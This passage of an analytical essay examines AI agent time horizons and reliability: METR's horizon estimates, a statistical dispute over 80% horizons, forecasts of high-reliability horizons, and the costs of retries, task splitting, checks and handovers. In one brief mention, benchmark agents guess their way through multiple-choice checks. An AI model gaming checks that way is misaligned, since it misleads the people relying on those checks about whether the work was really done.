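A company that wants an agent for one recurring job has an easier problem, because it can test that job hundreds of times and the agent's success rate on it may be far above the average for jobs of the same length. METR reports that on tasks that take people between 90 minutes and 3 hours, close to GPT-5's horizon on the old suite, GPT-5 passed every run on about a third of the tasks, failed every run on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. Agents may therefore already be reliable enough to handle some two-hour jobs. Passing six runs out of six isn't enough to show this for a particular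 job, though, because an agent with a 61% success rate would do so about one time in 20.

### Moss's claim that 80% horizons are ten times too long

Differences in difficulty also led to a dispute about what an 80% horizon means. Moss (2026), in *(Updated) METR’s data can’t distinguish between trajectories*, argued that METR's 80% horizons overstate what models can do by roughly a factor of ten. Moss analysed METR's results the way exam boards analyse students' answers, giving each AI model an ability and each task a difficulty. Difficulty rises with the logarithm of the time a human needs, but each task also has its own random deviation. These deviations were so large that a sizeable share of tasks were as hard for the models as typical tasks 22 times as long.

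Moss distinguishes two ways to define an 80% horizon. The typical horizon is the task length at which a model has an 80% chance of completing a task of average difficulty for that length. The marginal horizon is the length at which it has an 80% chance of completing a task chosen at random from tasks of that length. Moss considers the marginal horizon the useful one, because users can't choose to have only tasks of average difficulty.

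Suppose an agent has a 50% chance of completing a typical one-hour task, and its success rate on typical tasks follows a log-logistic curve in task length with a slope of 1.5. Suppose also that at every length, a third of tasks are typical, a third are as easy as typical tasks a tenth as long, and a third are as hard as typical tasks ten times as long.

| Task length | Easy tasks | Typical tasks | Hard tasks | Average |
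|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7 minutes | 99.9% | 96% | 44% | 80% |
| 24 minutes | 99% | 80% | 11% | 63% |
| 1 hour | 97% | 50% | 3% | 50% |

The typical 80% horizon is 24 minutes, but the marginal one is 7 minutes. It is shorter because the agent's success rate on easy tasks is already close to 100%, so they can't make up for the hard ones. At one hour, easy tasks raise the average success rate as much as hard tasks lower it, so both definitions give the same 50% horizon.

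For Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Moss calculated a typical 80% horizon of 21.1 minutes and a marginal one of 0.8 minutes. METR's figure was about 15 minutes. Because METR's formula doesn't include differences in difficulty, Moss took METR's horizons to be roughly typical horizons and concluded that they were far too long.

Thomas Kwa, first author of METR's paper, commented on Moss's post that METR's method is closer to the marginal definition. METR fits its curve to results from all tasks at each length, whether easy or hard. In the example above, it would fit the curve to the last column, where success reaches 80% at 7 minutes. METR never calculates the success rate on a task of average difficulty, so it cannot produce a typical horizon. For the strongest model in the analysis at the time, which Kwa took to be Claude Opus 4.5, METR's 80% horizon was 42 minutes, compared with about 110 minutes for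 Moss's typical horizon and 5 minutes for the marginal one.

Alexander Barry, a statistician who works with METR, agreed with Moss that the marginal definition is correct. A model that gives each task its own difficulty has to average over those difficulties to find a marginal horizon. In Barry's view, METR's simpler model doesn't need this step because differences in difficulty already flatten its fitted curve. Barry had built a Bayesian model that used the marginal definition, and its 80% horizons for leading models were about twice as long as METR's, rather than ten times shorter.

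Barry suggested that Moss's marginal horizons were short because of errors in the human times. Moss used one measure of spread for all tasks, including those whose times METR had only estimated. Errors in the estimates therefore exaggerate the differences in difficulty and shorten the marginal horizon. Barry handled timed and estimated tasks separately and defined the horizon using only the timed ones.

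Moss accepted that it was wrong to describe METR's horizons as typical, but still doubted that a method could produce marginal horizons without explicitly averaging over difficulty. Moss also acknowledged that a proper calculation would have to model the errors in human times. The public data give one time per task, so the result would depend mostly on the analyst's prior assumptions.

Kwa and Barry have the better argument. Nguyen and Fithian use the marginal definition, which bases a horizon on the average success rate across tasks of a given length. One of their models explicitly averages over difficulty, as Moss wanted, and its success curve for the strongest AI models nearly coincides with the log-logistic. If METR's 80% horizons were ten times too long, the two curves would be far apart. Errors in the human times probably make METR's 80% horizons too short. METR roughly estimates that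 they should be about 20% longer, but it can't rule out anything from no change to 50% longer.

Moss's distinction still matters for the 99% horizon. In the example above, a third of the tasks are hard, so the agent must pass 97% of the hard ones to complete 99% of all tasks. It reaches that rate only when tasks take about 35 seconds or less, whereas it completes 99% of typical tasks at almost 3 minutes.

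### How long high reliability takes to arrive

If horizons double every D months and the success curve keeps its shape, the horizon for success rate p reaches any given length

D · log2(T50/T_p)

months after the 50% horizon does. *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* uses METR's original seven-month doubling time and gives rounded delays of 1, 2, 4 and 6 years for 80%, 90%, 99% and 99.9%. Each further nine takes about two more years, the time that horizons need to grow tenfold.

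Horizons have been doubling faster than that. The new suite's summary, *METR have released Time Horizons 1.1*, gives a doubling time of 131 days since 2023, compared with 165 days on the old suite. Moss estimates 4.3 months. The table uses a rounded figure of four months.

| Success rate | Ord's estimate, 7 months | Exponential, 4 months | Weibull, 4 months | Log-logistic, 4 months |
|---|---|---|---|---|
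| 80% | 1 year | 7 months | 11 months | 10 months |
| 90% | 2 years | 11 months | 1.5 years | 1.3 years |
| 99% | 4 years | 2.0 years | 3.4 years | 2.7 years |
| 99.9% | 6 years | 3.1 years | 5.2 years | 4.0 years |

Claude Mythos Preview reached a 50% horizon of at least 16 hours in spring 2026. At this pace, an agent would complete 16-hour tasks 99% of the time by spring 2028 under the exponential model, around the start of 2029 under the log-logistic, and in autumn 2029 under the Weibull.

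The choice of curve therefore changes the 99% delay by well over a year. Uncertainty about the doubling time matters less. ErnestScribbler found that allowing for errors in the human times changed the doubling time by less than 10%, which would shift the longest of the three 99% delays by about four months. A fivefold disagreement about today's 99% horizon amounts to a difference in delay of only a little over nine months, because horizons grow fivefold in that time.

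The delays shrink if progress speeds up. Moss found that METR's results fit a steady exponential trend and an accelerating one about equally well. The marginal 80% horizon reaches one month of human work 25 months after the 50% horizon does on the steady trend, and 14 months after on the accelerating one. Both delays are longer than the table's 80% delays because Moss's marginal horizons are very short.

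METR expects horizons at higher success rates to follow a similar trend, because its 50% and 80% horizons have grown at similar rates. But the pattern could break if some failures occur regardless of task length. If an agent fails one task in 100 because it misreads the instructions, its success rate can't exceed 99% on even the shortest tasks, so halving its hazard on the rest of the work won't give it a 99% horizon. The delay between the 50% and 99% horizons reaching a given length would then depend on how quickly developers eliminate such mistakes, which the growth of the 50% horizon doesn't measure.

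Results from real work also give reason to doubt that the curve keeps its shape over time. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates that between March and October, agents' success rate on the company's own research tasks rose from 23% to 46% for tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% for tasks of four to eight hours. A log-logistic curve through the middle of these two ranges has a slope of about 1.0 in March and 0.66 in October. Its 50% horizon grows from about 50 minutes to 2 hours 13 minutes, doubling every five months. But its 80% horizon grows only from 13 minutes to 16, a rate at which it would double in about a year and a half.

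This calculation extends a curve from two groups of long tasks down to much shorter ones, so the 80% figures are rough. They agree with Naam, who estimates that the 80% horizon at OpenAI is about 16 minutes and finds that it grew much more slowly from June to October than METR's trend would predict. The flattening may come from uneven progress across kinds of work. OpenAI reports that agents working alone succeed 79% of the time at monitoring training runs, but only 25% of the time at writing code for the systems that run its models. If agents improve quickly at some kinds of work and slowly at others, the 50% horizon can keep doubling while the 99% horizon barely moves, and all the delays in the table would be too short.

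## Retrying and splitting long tasks

A user who needs an agent to complete a task longer than its 50% horizon can run it on the whole task until it succeeds, or cut the task into shorter parts and rerun only the parts that fail. The half-life model predicts how much agent time each approach takes, but its assumptions often fail in practice.

### Attempts and parts under a constant hazard

Suppose that attempts are independent, and that the user can check each result perfectly and for free. An agent that succeeds with probability p needs 1/p attempts on average. With a constant hazard, p is 2^(−t/h), so the average number of attempts is

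2^(t/h)

An agent with a 4-hour half-life has a 1 in 16 chance of completing a 16-hour task, so it needs 16 full attempts on average to succeed once. Each attempt covers 16 hours of human work, so one success takes an average of 256 human-hours' worth of agent work. There is a 36% chance that the first 16 attempts all fail, and it takes 36 attempts to have a 90% chance of at least one success.

If the user splits the task into four 4-hour parts and checks each one before starting the next, the agent needs two attempts per part on average. That makes 8 four-hour attempts, or 32 hours of work. In general, n equal parts take t · 2^(t/(nh)) hours on average.

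Splitting the task into four parts helps only if there are checks between the parts. Without them, the agent gets all four right one time in 16, the same as for the whole task. With checks, a failure wastes four hours of work instead of 16, and the agent keeps the parts it has finished. Stopping each attempt as soon as it fails would also save work, but the agent would still have to start from the beginning each time and would need about 87 hours on average.

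Retrying appears to take less work under the flatter curves that fit METR's data better. On a Weibull curve with a κ of 0.6, the same agent completes 20% of 16-hour tasks, which suggests about five attempts, or 79 hours of work. This estimate divides 1 by the success rate, which gives the average number of attempts only if all tasks of that length are equally hard.

### Tasks that fail again and again

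The agent described earlier, with a half-life of 30 minutes on hard tasks and 8 hours on easy ones, completes 36% of 4-hour tasks in one attempt when half the tasks are hard and half are easy. Allowing four attempts raises this only to 50%, because the agent needs 1.4 attempts on average for an easy task and 256 for a hard one. If every task had a 36% chance of success on each attempt, four attempts would complete 83%.

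In *The Retry Tax*, Huang (2026) measured this effect using recorded runs of the coding agent OpenHands with GPT-5 as its model. The agent had attempted each of 500 real software fixes four times. Huang put each task's runs in every possible order, stopped each sequence at the first success, and averaged the results.

| Attempts allowed | Tasks completed | Success rate of the last attempt | Cost per extra completion |
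|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 59.7% | 60% | $0.70 |
| 2 | 66.1% | 16% | $3.02 |
| 3 | 68.5% | 7% | $6.96 |
| 4 | 70.0% | 5% | $10.14 |

If each attempt had an independent 59.7% chance of success, up to four attempts per task would have completed 97% of the tasks. The average cost per completed task rose from $0.70 with one attempt to $1.32 with up to four. With independent attempts, it would have stayed at $0.70, because spending and completions would have grown in proportion.

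Huang also proves that this pattern holds whenever a task's chance of success and the cost of an attempt stay the same across attempts. The cost of an extra completion at attempt r is the cost of one attempt divided by the average success rate on the tasks still unsolved. Easy tasks tend to be solved first, so that success rate can only fall or stay level, and the cost of an extra completion never falls. A user can therefore stop as soon as an extra completion costs more than it is worth. By the table's figures, a user who values each fix at $5 would stop after two attempts.

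*Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, a Princeton study by Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), gives similar evidence for other kinds of work. They ran 15 models five times on each task in two benchmarks, τ-bench for customer service and GAIA for general research questions. They score a task's outcome consistency as (2p − 1)², where p is the share of runs that succeed. The score is 1 if all five runs have the same outcome, 0.36 if four do and 0.04 if three do.

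Princeton's *AI Agent Reliability Tracker* gives agents consistency scores from 0.55 to 0.87, averaged over both benchmarks. (An error in the original preprint gave every task with mixed results a score of 0, so figures quoted from it are too low.) These scores imply that two runs of the same task have different outcomes 8% to 28% of the time. An agent can also score high by failing consistently. The agent with the lowest accuracy, 16.7%, has a consistency of 0.80.

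An agent's accuracy and consistency together determine how often it repeats a success. In Princeton's results, GPT-5.5 averages 71% accuracy and an outcome consistency of 0.71. At those values, a second run of the same task would succeed about 87% of the time after a success, but only about 31% of the time after a failure. For the most consistent agent, which has 79% accuracy, the figures are about 95% and 19%. Rerunning failed tasks therefore helps less when an agent is more consistent.

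Retries within a session also bring diminishing returns. In *OmicsBench* (2026), a set of long bioinformatics studies, agents reached the passing score on 15% to 24% of subtasks at the first attempt and on 22% to 34% within three attempts. If attempts were independent, a 15% success rate would rise to 39% within three. *SkillHorizon* (2026) measured how often agents recovered after failing a check. Raising the limit from three further checks to seven increased recovery by only about 3.5 percentage points. Recovery was about 15 points lower on its 1M workloads than on its 64K ones.

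### What checks cost and what they miss

Suppose checking a result takes a person 10% as long as doing the work. Checking 16 attempts at the 16-hour task would then take 25.6 hours, so the user would save time by doing the task personally, even if the agent were free. The same is true of any task longer than about 3.3 half-lives. Splitting the 16-hour task into four parts reduces the checking time to 3.2 hours.

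Missed errors matter even more, because each retry is another chance for the check to accept a bad result. If the check catches 90% of bad results and accepts all good ones, an attempt at the whole 16-hour task produces an accepted good result 6.3% of the time and an accepted bad one 9.4% of the time. Retrying until a result is accepted therefore yields a bad one 60% of the time. Splitting the task into four parts and checking each in the same way lowers this to 32%, which is still high for work that has passed every check.

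Those figures assume the check is equally likely to catch any bad result. Real checks miss some kinds of errors more often than others, and an agent that keeps retrying may produce one that gets through. *OmicsBench* left multiple-choice subtasks out of its retry analysis because agents tended to guess their way through the options.

Asking the agent whether it succeeded is the cheapest check, but the answer is not very informative. Rabanser and colleagues had agents rate their confidence after each task. On customer-service tasks, most models' highest-confidence answers were no more accurate than a random selection of their answers. Confidence was modestly useful on research questions. Automatic checks can be wrong too. Earlier researchers had found errors in 24 of the 50 airline tasks in the customer-service benchmark, so the study used only the other 26. If a check rejects correct work,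 the user can end up paying for retries indefinitely.

### Handing over and joining parts

An agent that takes over part of a project has to learn what has already happened. The next table shows the average work needed to complete the 16-hour task, first if handovers take no work, then if catching up adds an hour of work to each part. Both cases again assume that checks are perfect and take no work.

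| Parts | Free handovers | One extra hour per part |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (no split) | 256 hours | 256 hours |
| 2 | 64 hours | 86 hours |
| 4 | 32 hours | 48 hours |
| 8 | 23 hours | 40 hours |
| 16 | 19 hours | 45 hours |

Smaller parts are always better if handovers take no time. If each handover requires an hour of catching up, the best choice in the table is eight 2-hour parts, and splitting further makes the job take longer.

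Stakenborg (2026), in *Agent Economics*, applies the constant-hazard model to an agent with a 5-hour half-life that costs about $18 for each hour of human work it attempts. For a 24-hour task, the agent costs 4.3 times as much as a person paid $150 an hour. Stakenborg estimates that splitting the task into four to eight parts reduces this to one or two times the human cost, but the essay's own figures suggest a larger saving. A 4-hour task costs about $195, so six would cost about $1,170, about a third of the $3,600 a person would cost. Each handover is charged at 10% of the person's hourly rate, so five would add $75. The total would reach the human cost only if each handover cost nearly $500.

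Handovers can cause serious problems because parts that each pass a check may not fit together. Stakenborg notes that information gets lost between parts, and that design decisions and original research often can't be split cleanly. In *OmicsBench*, every combination tested scored lower on subtasks that built on its own earlier answers. *Beyond the Leaderboard* (2026), a review of agent failures, reports that agents that get most individual tool calls or planning constraints right often fail the combined task. Some of these failures are expected, because the chances of success at each step multiply.

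Splitting can still work well when the parts are easy to define. *Do Multi-Agents Dream of Electric Screens?* (2026) divides phone operation among three agents, one that plans, one that decides and one that acts. Removing this division lowered success by 26 percentage points on one set of tasks but made no significant difference on short single-screen tasks. The work is split by role, so the result is stronger evidence for focused context than for shorter parts.

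*Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (2025) goes much further and gives every step to a separate model call, correcting errors at each step and discarding answers whose form suggests a mistake. The paper addresses the objection that a million calls create a million places to fail by arguing that one long call also becomes exponentially less likely to be correct as it gets longer. With a constant hazard, those two risks are equal, so the advantage must come from correcting errors at each step. Few office projects have steps that are so easy to separate and check.

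### Whether a fresh agent is more likely to fail

Hamilton's estimates of κ have led to a published argument that splitting a long plan among several agents is worse than having one agent retry it. According to this argument, if κ is below 1, an agent's risk of failure is highest early in a task and falls as it continues, so a fresh agent on each part would face the high early risk again.

For example, an agent with a 40-hour horizon and a κ of 0.7 would complete a 160-hour plan 16% of the time. If ten such agents each did 16 hours of the plan, each would succeed 69% of the time, but all ten would succeed only 2.6% of the time. If a single agent attempted the whole plan ten times, it would succeed at least once 83% of the time.

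This comparison gives the single agent ten attempts and the team only one. If the user checks each part and reruns the failures, each part takes 1.44 attempts on average, and the plan takes about 230 hours of work, compared with about 1,000 hours for retrying the whole plan. Splitting with good checks therefore takes less work, even if fresh agents do face a higher risk. This holds for any value of κ as long as handovers add little work, because success is always more likely on a shorter part.

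The claim about fresh agents also requires the hazard to fall within each task. A κ below 1 doesn't show this, since a mix of easy and hard tasks produces the same curve. The agent with two half-lives completes 58% of one-hour tasks overall. If every part of a 4-hour task is as hard per hour as the whole, four fresh agents working an hour each complete it 36% of the time, exactly as often as one agent working alone. Multiplying four of the 58% rates together gives only 12%, because it treats each part as if it came from a different, randomly chosen task, when parts of the same task are usually similar in difficulty.

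Zhao's repeated-run estimates showed no sign of a falling hazard and suggested a rising one for several strong models. If the risk rises as an agent works, fresh agents would help even without checks. With a within-task shape k of 2 and a 50% chance of completing 4 hours of work, one agent would complete a 16-hour task once in 65,536 attempts, while four fresh agents working 4 hours each in turn would complete it once in 16. This advantage disappears if long tasks are harder throughout.

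Replacing an agent partway through a task would test the claim more directly. *Monitor Accuracy Isn't the Answer* (2026) describes a small trial of this on four software tasks. When an agent makes three invalid tool calls in a row, a fresh copy of the model takes over with the existing files, the original request, and a summary of the changes so far, but without the earlier conversation. With only 20 attempts in each group, one extra success would raise the success rate by five percentage points, so the trial could detect only a very large benefit. It also replaces only agents that are already in trouble, so it provides little evidence about replacing one that is doing well.

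### How cost rises with task length

The calculations so far assume that an hour's worth of agent work costs the same regardless of task length. In *Are the Costs of AI Agents Also Rising Exponentially?* (December 2025), Ord found that the hourly cost rises as users push a model towards its longest tasks. He calculated this rate by dividing the cost per task by the model's 50% horizon, using a METR chart that shows how each model's horizon grows with spending per task.

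| Model | Task length | Cost per hour of human work |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 45 minutes | $13 |
| GPT-5 | 2 hours | $120 |
| o3 | 1.5 hours | $350 |
| Human engineer | any | $120 |

The rates are for one attempt, which fails half the time. With retries, a successful 2-hour task by GPT-5 would cost about $480, twice the human price. Two hours of work split into 45-minute parts, with each part checked, would cost about $52 if the parts were independent and easy to join. Splitting would make each attempt cheaper and reduce the work lost to failures.

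At each model's cheapest point, the hourly cost ranged from $0.40 for Grok 4 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet to $40 for o3. Models with longer horizons tended to cost more per hour, which Ord takes as moderate evidence that the hourly cost of frontier agents is rising exponentially. He warns that the chart covers few models and that its prices for OpenAI models may be several times too high. If GPT-5's costs are too high by the same factor at every task length, using it for whole 2-hour tasks could be cheaper than hiring a person, but splitting the tasks would still cut the cost about ninefold.

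Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026) replies that Ord compared only models that were the best available at release. It roughly estimates that the cost of reaching any fixed level of ability falls 5- to 10-fold a year. For example, the cost of scoring about 27% on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, fell about threefold in the eight months to December 2025. Both can be right, since the newest agents may cost more per hour on the longest tasks they can do while last year's longest tasks become cheap.

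When a task is many half-lives long, lengthening the agent's half-life reduces the cost of retries more than cheaper computing does. For an 8-hour task, Stakenborg estimates that an agent with a 1-hour half-life costs 135 times as much as a human if each step costs $0.25. Cutting the price of a step to $0.01 lowers the ratio to 5.4. Keeping the price at $0.25 but lengthening the half-life to 5 hours lowers it to 1.5, because the agent then needs about 3 attempts instead of 256.
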